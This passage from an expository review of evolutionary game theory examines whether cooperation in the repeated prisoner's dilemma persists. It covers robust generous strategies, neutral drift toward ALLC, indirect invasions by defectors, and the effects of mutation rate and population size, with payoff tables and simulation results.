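GTFT with q = 0.3 narrowly fails this stricter test. A mutant could use an opening signal to recognise its own copies, cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. It would earn 0.9 against residents and 2 against its copies, while residents would lose 0.3 against it. In a large population, these mutants earn more than residents once their share exceeds about 32%. This threshold is just under one third, so weak selection slightly favours them. But with N = 100 and β = 1, a single such mutant has only about two chances in a billion of taking over. So a strategy can be outside the weak-selection set and still be very safe when payoffs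 strongly influence whom people copy.

### What populations did in the simulations

Stewart and Plotkin first simulated populations that could play only zero-determinant strategies. They started 1,000 populations of 100 players each at extortionate strategies, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, and introduced one mutant at a time. The populations moved to generosity, as the theory predicts, because selection helps a robust generous strategy replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in populations of more than two.

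The main test drew mutants from the full four-dimensional space of memory-one strategies, and each mutant either took over or disappeared before the next arrived. Selection was weaker in larger populations, so that Nβ stayed at 100, and each run lasted until ten million mutants had taken over. Except in very small populations, the residents were within a distance of 0.05 of a robust zero-determinant strategy more than 100 times as often as expected by chance. Populations avoided extortionate strategies.

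This is strong evidence that selection favours such strategies. The geometry of the set suggests that its neighbourhood fills only about a thousandth of the strategy space, so a hundredfold excess would still mean that populations played these strategies only roughly a tenth of the time. Other cooperative strategies also did well, including those near win-stay, lose-shift.

In a third group of simulations, generous strategies competed with a few well-known ones in populations of 2 to 1,000 players, with both low and high mutation rates. Defectors did best in the smallest populations, while generous strategies and win-stay, lose-shift did best in larger ones. Which of these two did better depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies available.

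In these models, robust cooperators keep defectors out, and selection helps most generous strategies replace almost any other strategy. A population may therefore cooperate much of the time even if cooperation sometimes collapses. The simulations measure how much populations cooperate over the long run, so they are better evidence that cooperation returns after a collapse than that drift never leads to one.

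Two other studies give some idea of how general the set is. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that, in the absence of errors, exactly the same memory-one strategies enforce cooperation when players take turns as when they move together. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, extend the analysis to games with more than two players and find that longer memories offer more ways to stabilise cooperation, especially in small groups.

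### How the set shrinks when payoffs evolve

All of this assumes that b and c stay fixed. The 2014 paper instead lets mutations change a player's payoffs as well as its strategy. Larger benefits come with larger costs, according to b = γc + k. In the main example γ is 1.25 and the game starts at b = 3 and c = 1, so k is 1.75.

In a cooperating population, selection favours mutations that raise b − c, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Each extra unit of cost brings 1.25 units of benefit, so b and c both grow. But b/c falls, and the robustness conditions depend on this ratio. The table applies Stewart and Plotkin's formulas to four points in this process. Self-defectors are strategies with p(DD) = 0, which keep defecting against one another.

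| c | b | b/c | b − c | Share of self-cooperators that are robust | Share of self-defectors that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 2.33 | 4.67 | 2 | 2.33 | 46% | 21% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 21% | 30% |
| 35 | 45.5 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 12% | 36% |

*Robust shares under strong selection, for b = 1.25c + 1.75.*

By the third row, the payoff from mutual cooperation is 75% higher than at the start, but the robust share of the self-cooperators has fallen by more than two thirds. A population can leave the robust set without changing how it plays. GTFT with q = 0.5 is robust at the start but not once b/c falls to 2. With q = 0.3, it stays robust until b/c falls to about 1.43, when b is 14 and c is 9.8.

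Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100,000 populations of 100 players with β = 1. Cooperative strategies dominated while payoffs were fixed, but defectors quickly took over after payoffs began to evolve. Average payoffs also often fell, even though the potential reward for cooperation kept rising. Cooperation also collapsed when selection was weak, when strategies changed only in small steps, and when payoff mutations were rarer than strategy mutations.

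Other relationships between costs and benefits gave different results. When b could grow while c stayed fixed, cooperation remained common. With γ = 0.75 and starting values of b = 6 and c = 5, selection lowered both values, which raised b/c, and cooperators replaced defectors. Cooperation also increased when each player's mutations determined the benefit their partner received.

In another version, a cooperator facing a defector could evolve to recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation again collapsed at first. The game then changed into a snowdrift game, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting, and pairs of players came to alternate between cooperation and defection.

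The set's protection therefore depends on a feature of the game that selection may change. In these simulations, cooperation collapses because of payoff changes that selection favours, so the results do not show that drift destroys cooperation. They do show that robust cooperators can be common and later lose their robustness without any defector exploiting a weakness in the original game.

### Drift out of the robust set

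Even with fixed payoffs, nothing stops a population from drifting out of the robust set toward excessive forgiveness. Stewart and Plotkin describe robust strategies as neutral to one another and resistant to everything outside the set, but their proof shows that all other self-cooperators, and only those, can neutrally invade a robust self-cooperator, whether or not they are robust themselves.

In a population of 100 GTFT players with q = 0.3, a mutant with q = 0.8 has the same 1% chance of taking over as one with q = 0.2, and so does an ALLC mutant. Once ALLC or the q = 0.8 strategy has taken over, selection can help a defector spread. García and van Veelen call this two-step process an indirect invasion. At b/c = 3, 29% of self-cooperators are not robust, so a population that drifted evenly among all self-cooperators would be open to invasion 29% of the time.

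Equalizers, which give every opponent the same payoff, show most clearly that a robust strategy need not last. For example, when b = 3 and c = 1, GTFT with q = 2/3 is an equalizer because every opponent earns exactly 2 against it. No mutant can earn more against equalizers than the residents do, so they count as robust under strong selection. But every mutant is neutral, and drift soon removes the equalizers. Stewart and Plotkin found that populations spent less than 0.01% of their time near them.

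In their 2014 paper, Stewart and Plotkin account for drift when they estimate how much time a population spends cooperating. They treat the population as moving between self-cooperation, self-defection and alternation. The share of time in each is proportional to g/h, where g is the chance of entering that type of behaviour and h is the chance of leaving it. They count only robust strategies when calculating g. They average h over all strategies of the type, robust or not, because they assume that drift spreads the population among them. The estimates match their simulations closely.

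The theory thus shows that selection cannot take a population directly from a robust cooperative strategy to defection. It does not show how long drift takes to reach a non-robust cooperative strategy, or whether defectors arrive while the population is using it. Both events can occur in the simulations, but the results give only their combined effect on the time spent cooperating. The simulations introduce mutants one at a time into a uniform population, so they also omit the case where defectors restore the share of TFT in a mixture.

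Drift plays a constructive role in an earlier study, *Whence tit-for-tat?* (1996). Crowley and Sargent simulated the evolution of strategies made up of two interacting rules. No strategy was evolutionarily stable, but TFT could dominate for a time, particularly in larger populations and longer games. They identify drift among behaviourally equivalent strategies as the key mechanism, but in summarising the result they don't specify which strategies drifted or in which direction.

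Drift could help explain both TFT's rise and its fall. Among defectors, drift can spread suspicious TFT, which helps TFT get started. Among cooperators, it can raise or lower TFT's share. Because TFT's dominance was only temporary, the result is better evidence that drift helps create reciprocity than that drift preserves it. Crowley and Sargent expect TFT to matter most under conditions that include a moderate population size and defectors that appear with moderate frequency.

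### Punishing those who fail to punish

Bendor and Swistak propose a strategy, conformity, to limit drift towards excessive forgiveness. It begins by treating everyone as a friend, cooperates with friends and defects against foes. A player becomes a foe by defecting against a friend or by cooperating with a foe. Conformity requires players to know how others have treated one another, whereas a TFT player needs to remember only their own partner's last move.

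While everyone cooperates, ALLC can spread among conformity players by drift, just as it can among TFT players. When a defector arrives, ALLC cooperates with it, so the conformity players start to punish ALLC as well. Under TFT, ALLC players suffer only the losses defectors inflict on them. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a very long game, Bendor and Swistak calculate that strategies of this kind are secure if they make up at least two thirds of the population.

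ALLC could still exceed one third before any defector appears. Bendor and Swistak acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, because drift is slow. In a population of 100, a single ALLC mutant has about a 3% chance of reaching 34 players, and in a population of 1,000 about a 0.3% chance of reaching 334. But many ALLC mutants may arise between one defector and the next, so the protection again depends on how often defectors appear.

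TFT can also drift into a population of conformity players, even when defectors are present. The two strategies cooperate with each other and punish defectors, so they behave identically when only these three types are present. As TFT spreads, fewer players remain to punish ALLC for tolerating defectors.

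## The case that neutrality opens the way to defectors

Conformity has the same weakness as TFT, because players cannot punish a change in strategy that has no visible effect. Researchers who see drift as dangerous argue that every strategy in the repeated game has this problem. They accept that selection keeps defectors out of a population of TFT players, but they don't expect the population to keep playing TFT. They argue that some sequence of mutants leads out of any cooperative state, no matter how its members retaliate.

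### Changes that nobody can see

Selten and Hammerstein made this point in 1984 using tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving strategy that earns the same as tit-for-tat (TFT) in a TFT population. Bendor and Swistak recount this example in *Evolutionary Equilibria* (1998) and add that every strategy that never defects first is a neutral mutant of TFT.

They also suggest two reasons why such mutants may be common outside the models. First, an unused ability can decay. TFT players who meet only cooperators never need to retaliate, so some may stop being ready to. Second, people who imitate a successful player see the player's moves and have to guess the rule behind them. Someone watching two TFT players sees only cooperation, which fits infinitely many rules, and ALLC is the simplest of these.

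If imitators often guess wrongly in this way, lenient strategies appear more often than a low mutation rate alone would produce. Their share may also rise steadily, whereas pure drift is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Bendor and Swistak offer this as a plausible hypothesis but do not measure how often it happens.

### Boyd and Lorberbaum's example

A neutral mutant does no harm if it merely survives. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that several mutants together can have a more serious effect, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. Their example adds suspicious TFT, which defects on the first move.

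| Payoff per round to | against TFT | against tit-for-two-tats | against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | 2 | 1.70 |
| Suspicious TFT | 1.11 | 2.10 | 0 |

*Payoffs for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.*

Suspicious TFT earns 3 in the first round against tit-for-two-tats and 2 in every later round, an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.10. Against TFT, its opening defection leads the two strategies to take turns defecting, so it earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, an average of (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) = 1.11.

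Suspicious TFT therefore cannot invade a population of TFT players, who earn 2. But if tit-for-two-tats drifts to a share s of the population, a rare suspicious TFT player earns 2.10s + 1.11(1 − s), which exceeds 2 once s is above about 0.90. In a population of 100, the descendants of a single tit-for-two-tats mutant have roughly a 1% chance of reaching that share by drift.

Before that point, suspicious TFT dies out whenever it appears, but it still changes the mixture. Tit-for-two-tats does much better against it than TFT does, because it avoids alternating retaliation. If 1% of the population plays suspicious TFT, tit-for-two-tats leads TFT by 0.008. If 1% plays ALLD instead, TFT leads tit-for-two-tats by only 0.0009, because TFT stops cooperating with a defector one round sooner.

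This complicates the argument that frequent invasions protect cooperation. Failed invasions by ALLD make a population less lenient, but failed invasions by suspicious TFT always make it slightly more lenient. Under the replicator equation, a group of suspicious TFT players that starts at 1% of a nearly pure TFT population raises the ratio of tit-for-two-tats to TFT by about 0.9% before it disappears. In an even mixture of the two strategies, the group declines more slowly and raises the ratio by about 2%.

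In this example, TFT is unstable, but cooperation suffers little. Once suspicious TFT has invaded a population of tit-for-two-tats players, the two strategies settle at shares of about 6% and 94%, and the average payoff is still 1.98. ALLD cannot invade tit-for-two-tats, because it exploits that strategy for only two rounds and averages 0.57.

The alternator is a far more harmful mutant. It defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, whatever its partner does. Because it never defects twice in a row, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates, and the alternator earns 3 and 2 in turn, averaging 2.53 per round. It can invade a TFT population once just 63% of it plays tit-for-two-tats, and it can replace tit-for-two-tats completely. Alternators earn only 0.95 per round against each other, while ALLD earns 1.42 against them, so defectors can then take over.

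### Why the argument covers every pure strategy

Boyd and Lorberbaum's result applies to every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses its moves at random. Tkadlec and colleagues summarise the idea by saying that, for any resident population, one can construct a mixture of mutants that does well in it.

The TFT example shows how to construct a neutral mutant that can gain an advantage over the residents. The construction uses a move that residents never make among themselves, such as an opening defection. The first mutant differs from the residents only in how it responds to this move. Because residents never make the move, this mutant is neutral. A second mutant makes the move, then rewards the first mutant's response or punishes the residents' response. As long as some of the second mutants are present, the first mutant earns more than the residents.

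No response avoids the problem, because none is best against every partner. TFT's immediate retaliation works well against ALLD but badly against suspicious TFT. A resident that forgave the first defection would do well against suspicious TFT, but could lose ground to a stricter mutant when intruders exploit forgiveness.

The argument rules out evolutionary stability, but it does not follow that cooperation will collapse. That depends on whether drift can take the population to a state where a less cooperative strategy has an advantage.

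### Robustness against indirect invasions

Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, turns this question into a definition. Let P be the common strategy and Q a mutant. Q performs equally well if

u(Q, P) = u(P, P) and u(Q, Q) = u(P, Q).

A mutant Q performs better against P if u(Q, P) > u(P, P), or if u(Q, P) = u(P, P) and u(Q, Q) > u(P, Q). An indirect invasion is a chain of strategies starting from P in which each new strategy performs equally well against the one before it, except the last, which performs better. P is robust against indirect invasions if no mutant performs better against it and no such chain exists.

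This standard is weaker than evolutionary stability and stronger than neutral stability. A strategy that meets it belongs to a set that is stable as a whole under the replicator equation. Random drift can move a finite population within the set, but selection opposes small departures from it. A cooperative set of this kind would be enough to support the protective view.

Whether TFT is robust against indirect invasions depends on which other strategies can occur. Suppose that only TFT, ALLD and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with q = 0.3 exist. TFT and GTFT can replace each other by drift, but ALLD earns less than 2 against either, so it cannot invade and TFT is robust. If ALLC is also possible, it can replace TFT by drift and ALLD can then invade, so TFT is no longer robust.

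This standard requires the resident strategy and every strategy the population could reach by drift to resist invasion. It is stricter than evolutionary robustness, which tests the residents against one mutant at a time. The two sides can therefore agree on all the payoffs and still disagree about whether GTFT is stable.

### A way out of every equilibrium

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that when the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a neutral mutant that can drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage. The result also holds for other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict in a single round, and for equilibria in which a finite number of strategies coexist.

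The theorem needs a rich set of strategies. García and van Veelen allow any deterministic rule that sets a player's move based on the history of play between the two partners. They also assume that nobody makes mistakes, because, as Hilbe and colleagues note, these stepping-stone invasions are not always possible when players do. Finally, a strategy's complexity must not reduce its payoff.

One way to build the neutral mutant is to remove a strategy's retaliation. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) does this by making the mutant respond to defection as the original strategy would respond to cooperation. The mutant behaves exactly like the residents when it plays against them, but ALLD earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. The mutant of TFT is ALLC, which gives the familiar chain from TFT through ALLC to ALLD.

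The theorem's full result applies to equilibria with an intermediate level of cooperation, which have paths out toward both more and less cooperation. For example, a resident might defect in odd rounds and cooperate in even ones, but defect forever if its partner departs from this pattern. Two such residents earn 0.95 each. ALLD earns only 0.27 against a resident, because the resident never cooperates again after ALLD first departs from the pattern in round two.

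- **Towards less cooperation.** The alternator follows the same pattern but ignores what its partner does, so it is neutral among the residents. If it becomes common, ALLD earns 1.42 against it and can invade.
- **Towards more cooperation.** A different neutral mutant follows the pattern too, but responds to an opening act of cooperation by cooperating from then on. If it becomes common, a player who cooperates in every round loses 1 in the first and gains 2 in each later one. This player's average is 1.70, well above 0.95.

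In both cases the neutral mutant differs from the residents only in how it would respond to something they never do. A path towards less cooperation starts from a mutant that fails to punish a defection, and a path towards more cooperation starts from one that rewards an act of cooperation.

García and van Veelen point out in their 2018 paper that these paths remain open however much memory or computational power strategies have. Even a sophisticated strategy cannot tell ALLC from TFT while everyone cooperates. It could occasionally defect to test its partners, but those defections would lower payoffs and give an advantage to players who skipped the test.

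### Leaving defection by the same route

A population of defectors can also drift, because suspicious TFT is neutral towards ALLD. García and van Veelen combine suspicious TFT with what they call cooperate-tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's last move. It averages 1.70 against suspicious TFT, losing 1 in the first round and earning 2 in each later round, but −0.19 against ALLD, losing 1 in each of the first two rounds and then defecting.

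If suspicious TFT makes up a share s of the population and ALLD makes up the rest, cooperate-tit-for-tat earns 1.70s − 0.19(1 − s), which is positive once s exceeds about 10%. The threshold is exactly the same for ordinary TFT, which earns less against suspicious TFT because the two take turns retaliating, but also loses less to ALLD.

This path out of defection requires less drift than the one from TFT to ALLD, for which ALLC must exceed 63% of the population. In a population of 100, one suspicious TFT mutant among defectors has about a 9% chance of reaching 11 players, while one ALLC mutant among TFT players has less than a 2% chance of reaching 64. On this measure alone, defection looks more fragile than cooperation.

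These strategies can form a complete cycle:

| Common strategy | It earns | Newcomer | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2 | Tit-for-two-tats | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2 | Alternator | 2.53 |
| Alternator | 0.95 | ALLD | 1.42 |
| ALLD | 0 | Suspicious TFT | 0 |
| Suspicious TFT | 0 | TFT | 0.89 |

*Payoffs per round against the common strategy, for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.*

Two of the five steps rely on drift, and selection favours the newcomer in the other three. Populations can also take many other routes. For example, a shorter route to ALLD could pass through ALLC instead of tit-for-two-tats and the alternator.

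The theorem's condition on δ matters most for a population leaving defection. Someone has to cooperate first, at a cost of c, and can benefit only by gaining more than c in later rounds. The most generous possible neutral mutant would respond to one act of cooperation by cooperating in every later round. Against this mutant, a player who cooperated once and then always defected would expect to gain δb/(1 − δ) − c. This is positive only if δ > c/(b + c), or one quarter in the example. In shorter games, no neutral mutant can reward cooperation enough to offset c, so ALLD is robust against indirect invasions.

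Neutral exits from cooperation don't need long games the way cooperation itself does. The older results have a similar limit. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes the proofs that no evolutionarily stable strategy exists as applying to players who maintain long-term relationships.

### Simulations with an unlimited set of strategies

The theorem shows that paths exist, but not that a population will follow them. To test whether populations do, García and van Veelen simulated them with no fixed list of strategies. They represented each strategy as a finite state automaton, a machine with internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state, which depends on whether the partner cooperates or defects. TFT needs two states and ALLC needs one. Automata can have any number of states and can approximate any deterministic strategy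 as closely as desired.

The examples in the 2018 paper have populations of 512 and 1,024 players. The payoffs are those for b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff so that none is negative. With δ at 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. In every generation, the program pairs the players at random for a repeated game. It then draws a whole new generation, choosing parents with probability proportional to their payoffs. Each new player mutates with probability 0.0001. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the move in a state or changes a transition between states.

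Runs typically start with everyone playing ALLD. At both population sizes, average payoffs rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation spread and collapsed. The changes were smoother in the larger population because chance differences between individuals averaged out.

Because mutants were always present in small numbers, García and van Veelen then needed a rule for deciding when a population had left an equilibrium. They recorded the smallest group of strategies that together made up at least 90% of the population. As long as one strategy held that share, they ignored changes in the rest. When a new combination reached the threshold, they checked whether the arriving strategy was advantageous, disadvantageous or neutral.

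An exit counted as indirect if one or more neutral mutants spread and then a mutant with an advantage followed. In the other kind of exit, a mutant with a disadvantage became common by luck. If a population drifted through several equilibria before the advantageous mutant arrived, this counted as one indirect invasion, so long drift could not inflate the total.

A separate program checked whether a common strategy was an equilibrium by comparing the highest payoff any opponent could earn against it with the payoff it earned against itself. In large populations, nearly all the strategies that became common were equilibria. Selection was therefore working as the theory assumes, but the populations still moved from one strategy to another.

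In the 2016 study, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100% at 1,000. Populations of this size rarely left an equilibrium in any other way. These figures include exits from defection as well as from cooperation, so drift did not necessarily cause 80% of the collapses of cooperation.

The thresholds for TFT help explain why. In a population of 512 TFT players and defectors with δ = 0.75, defectors earn more than TFT players only once they exceed 83% of the population. A lone defector's descendants would have to grow to 427 players with selection against them at every step. ALLC has to reach only 285 players before a defector can invade, and selection does not oppose ALLC's spread. Larger populations make direct invasion by defectors far less likely, while the chance that one neutral mutant reaches a given share falls only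 in inverse proportion to population size.

### Whether populations find these paths often enough to matter

A path might exist and still be too hard to find to matter in practice. The repeated game has infinitely many strategies, and the right two mutants have to arrive in the right order. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), the working paper that preceded the 2016 article, acknowledges that such paths could be rare compared with the number of possible strategies, but reports that simulated populations found them with a reasonable mutation process. These populations typically moved from one equilibrium to another by a series of indirect invasions.

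The worry about the number of strategies has a good answer. Many different mutants can serve as the first step, because any loss of retaliation is enough. For example, a single mutation turns TFT into ALLC by changing the transition that follows a partner's defection. ALLD can often serve as the second step.

This case is weaker as an answer to how long cooperation lasts, because the share of exits that are indirect does not show how often exits happen. In the population of 512, a new mutant appears about once in twenty generations. Even if every mutant were an ALLC player in a pure TFT population, only one in 285 would reach the share that lets defectors in. By this rough calculation, there would be about one success in 5,600 generations, and successes would be rarer if most mutants were of other kinds.

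Such long waits may explain why some early simulations made cooperation look more stable. In 1993, David Fogel evolved automata with up to eight states in populations of 100, mostly for 200 generations and occasionally for 1,000. Cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but García and van Veelen consider the runs too short to show whether it would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren ran simulations for up to 90,000 generations and found repeated cycles. Axelrod's earlier simulations had produced some cycles in populations of 20 within at most 150 generations, so small populations can change much faster.

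The evidence on how much time populations spend cooperating is mixed. The 2010 paper predicted that they would be "(somewhat) reciprocal and (reasonably) cooperative" on average. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), which also allows every finite automaton, reports that cooperation and defection alternated without end and that defection was substantially more frequent. The study attributes this to indirect invasions.

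That result holds even though escaping from defection takes less drift. With δ = 0.75, suspicious TFT must drift to about 26% of a population of defectors, while ALLC must drift to 56% of a population of TFT players. But the mutants also have to appear, and van Veelen and García observe that paths into cooperation typically require more complex strategies, whereas paths out often go through simpler ones. ALLD needs only one state. To become suspicious TFT, it must gain a second state and a transition to it when the partner cooperates, while TFT can lose its retaliation in one step.

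The way mutations arise can therefore affect the level of cooperation as much as the payoffs do. García and van Veelen conclude that research should pay more attention to how players explore new strategies than to how clever those strategies are. This dependence on mutation also limits how far their results apply. Mutations to automata are a convenient model, but animals and people may vary their behaviour in quite different ways. A process that often produced suspicious TFT and seldom produced ALLC could favour cooperation.

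Population structure also matters. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* finds that repetition leads to high levels of cooperation, through conditional strategies, once players are slightly more likely to meet their own type. Suppose each player meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a rare TFT player among defectors earns 2r − 0.1(1 − r), which is positive when r exceeds about 5%. TFT can then invade defectors directly, without suspicious TFT first spreading by drift.

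The same tendency makes cooperation harder to invade, because defectors meet one another more often and earn nothing when they do. At r = 0.1, ALLD can spread in a mix of TFT and ALLC only if ALLC makes up more than 71% of the population, compared with 63% when players meet at random. At r = 1/3, a rare defector cannot earn more than the cooperators, even if they all play ALLC.

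## How often defectors appear and how large the population is

In García and van Veelen's simulations, populations repeatedly moved away from cooperation. In Sigmund's analysis, by contrast, defectors that arrive early leave the remaining cooperators safer. Much of this difference comes from when defectors appear. The easiest case to calculate, and the least favourable to Sigmund's argument, is the one in which mutants are so rare that each takes over or dies out before the next appears.

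### The cycle when mutants are rare

A population with very rare mutation almost always consists of a single strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) show that the time spent in mixtures of two strategies shrinks in proportion to the mutation rate μ, and the time spent in mixtures of three shrinks faster still. The strategy everyone plays and the time until another replaces it are therefore enough to describe the population.

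With ALLD, TFT and ALLC, the population usually moves in a cycle. TFT replaces ALLD, ALLC replaces TFT by drift, and ALLD replaces ALLC. If a mutant of the next strategy in the cycle takes over with probability ρ (its fixation probability), on average 1/ρ such mutants must appear before one succeeds. When all types of mutant are equally common, the time spent at each strategy is therefore proportional to 1/ρ.

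For a population of 100 with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and β = 1, these waits are very unequal:

- **From ALLD to TFT.** A TFT mutant takes over with a probability of 4.7%, so about 21 mutants are needed.
- **From TFT to ALLC.** The mutant is neutral and takes over with a probability of 1/N, so 100 mutants are needed.
- **From ALLC to ALLD.** A defector takes over with a probability of 64%, so fewer than two mutants are needed.

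The population therefore spends most of its time playing TFT. Neutral drift eventually ends each period of cooperation, but it is the slowest step in the cycle.

The waiting time at TFT grows in proportion to the population size, N. The waiting time at ALLD also grows with N, slowly at first and then much faster.

| N | TFT takes over ALLD | ALLC takes over TFT | Time at ALLD | Time at TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
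| 100 | 4.7% | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 17% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.58% | 0.2% | 25% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | 0.05% | 92% | 8% |

*Fixation probabilities and shares of time with very rare mutation, for b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and β = 1. The shares also allow for TFT replacing ALLC by drift. ALLC accounts for the remaining 1% or less.*

The reversal occurs because TFT players earn less than ALLD players until they make up about 6% of the population. In a population of 100, TFT has to spread by chance imitation from a single mutant to only 7 players. In a population of 2,000, it has to spread to about 112, with selection against it nearly all the way. The probability of this falls exponentially with the population size N, while the probability that ALLC displaces TFT falls only as 1/N.

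Stronger selection has a similar effect. With β = 10 instead of 1, a population of 100 spends about 65% of its time at ALLD. TFT is less likely to overcome its early disadvantage, but ALLC drifts into a TFT population as easily as before because it has no disadvantage for selection to magnify.

### Opposite results for the same cycle

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied these three strategies in finite populations with mutation. The populations cycled through them and could spend practically all their time at TFT. The classical theory of infinite populations would instead predict defection, because ALLD is the only one of the three that does strictly better than both others once everyone plays it.

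Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak later proved what looks like the reverse. Their theorem allows the strategies ALLD, ALLC and GTFT with any forgiveness q strictly between 0 and 1, and again assumes that mutation is very rare. As the population grows, the share of time it spends at ALLD approaches 100%, whatever the values of q and c/b.

The proof depends on how fast each fixation probability shrinks as the population size N grows. GTFT and ALLC replace each other with probability 1/N, and ALLD replaces ALLC with probability at least on the order of 1/N. Every other takeover becomes exponentially unlikely. A large population can therefore go from GTFT to ALLC to ALLD in two fairly easy steps, but every path back to cooperation includes an exponentially unlikely one.

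This result requires ALLC. With only ALLD and GTFT, Tkadlec and colleagues find that large populations spend almost all their time cooperating if q is below (b − c)/(b + c), which is one half for b = 3 and c = 1. Each strategy is then exponentially unlikely to take over the other, but GTFT is more likely to take over ALLD than the reverse. Adding ALLC lets the population drift neutrally from GTFT to ALLC, and the outcome switches from nearly complete cooperation to nearly complete defection.

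Forgiveness explains much of the contrast with the 2005 study. TFT loses to a defector only in the first round, while GTFT also loses an average of qc in every later round. With q = 0.3, GTFT must make up about 29% of a population of defectors before it earns more than they do, compared with 6% for TFT. In the example above, replacing TFT with this GTFT raises the share of time that a population of 100 spends at ALLD from 17% to 99%.

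The length of the game matters for the same reason. If there are so many rounds that the first has no effect on average payoffs, and nobody makes mistakes, a lone TFT player earns as much as the defectors around it. A second TFT player then gives both an advantage. In a population of 10,000, it takes about 90 TFT mutants on average before one takes over ALLD, but 10,000 ALLC mutants before one takes over TFT, so the population spends about 99% of its time at TFT. Letting N grow while the payoff lost by meeting defectors stays fixed gives the opposite result from making that loss negligible first.

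Mistakes can reverse the result even for TFT. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) models an infinitely repeated game in which players sometimes make the wrong move. When mutation is rare, large populations settle entirely on TFT if only ALLD and TFT are available, but entirely on ALLD once ALLC is added. ALLC is no longer neutral against TFT, because it avoids the long series of retaliations that a mistake starts between two TFT players. Its chance of taking over a TFT population therefore stays above some fixed positive value, however large the population is.

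*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) gives an example of both steps in a population of 100. A TFT mutant takes over ALLD with a probability of 1.3%, slightly higher than a neutral mutant's. ALLC then invades TFT easily because of the errors.

All these results leave out the restoring effect of defectors. When each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears, a defector never arises in a mixture of TFT and ALLC. It arises either in a pure TFT population, where it dies out and changes nothing, or in a pure ALLC population, where it probably takes over.

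### When mutants overlap

The assumption that mutations are rare is hard to meet for neutral mutants because they take so long to spread. In a population of 100, a neutral mutant that takes over needs about 19,800 revisions to do so. If one revision in a hundred is a mutation, about 200 more mutants appear in that time. Even at one in ten thousand, about two appear. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, mutation rates estimated from experiments with people are also far above the level at which the rare-mutation approximation is valid.

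They therefore simulated populations at many rates. The main simulations used all reactive strategies, which cooperate with one probability after the partner cooperates and with another after the partner defects. Players earned their average payoff from infinitely repeated games with everyone else. In each generation, every player adopted a random strategy with probability μ and otherwise revised its strategy by pairwise imitation. Selection was fairly strong (β = 10), and the runs lasted at least a billion updates.

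When mutation was rare, populations cooperated little unless the benefit was more than twice the cost. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.01, populations of 100 and 200 cooperated at high rates even when the benefit was less than twice the cost. The best mutation rates for populations of 100 were between 0.01 and 0.03. For memory-one strategies, they were a little higher, between 0.03 and 0.05.

When every revision was a random mutation, players cooperated half the time. As the mutation rate fell, cooperation first dropped almost to zero, because ALLD earns the most in a population of random strategies. Cooperation then jumped to high levels at a mutation rate of around 0.1 and declined again as the rate approached 0.0001.

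The same two kinds of strategy were common throughout. One kind defected after every defection and cooperated too rarely after cooperation to sustain it. The other was close to GTFT with q no higher than 1 − c/b, the most generous value that still makes defection unprofitable. The defecting kind was more common at a mutation rate of μ = 0.0001, and the generous kind became more common at intermediate rates.

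### What the three-strategy model isolates

To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to a few strategies. With only ALLD and GTFT, cooperation had neither a low point at high mutation rates nor a peak at intermediate ones. Adding ALLC brought back both the low point and the peak, whether the three types of mutant were equally common or most mutants were defectors.

One example has three strategies, a population of N = 100 and c/b = 0.7, and its GTFT players forgive one defection in ten. Below a mutation rate of about 0.004, almost everyone defected almost all the time. This matches the rare-mutation calculation, in which a GTFT mutant takes over an ALLD population only about once in 225,000 attempts, whereas an ALLC mutant takes over a GTFT population once in 100. But at mutation rates between 0.025 and 0.063, most players used GTFT and about 90% of moves were cooperative.

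Rare mutation harms cooperation only because it lets GTFT drift into ALLC, which defectors can exploit. Tkadlec and colleagues confirmed this by replacing ALLC with a second copy of ALLD. Defecting mutants were then twice as common, yet cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

They attribute the benefit of more frequent mutation to two effects. In a population of defectors, mutation keeps introducing GTFT players, so they more often become numerous enough to profit from meeting one another. In a cooperative population, it keeps introducing a few defectors. GTFT then earns more than ALLC because it cooperates less often with defectors, and selection counteracts the drift.

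Contact with defection is apparently enough to give reciprocators some protection, even if the defectors are unsuccessful or cannot pass on their behaviour. In another version, players occasionally used a random strategy in a game without changing the strategy that others could copy from them. Cooperation still peaked at intermediate rates of this kind of variation, although the effect was generally smaller.

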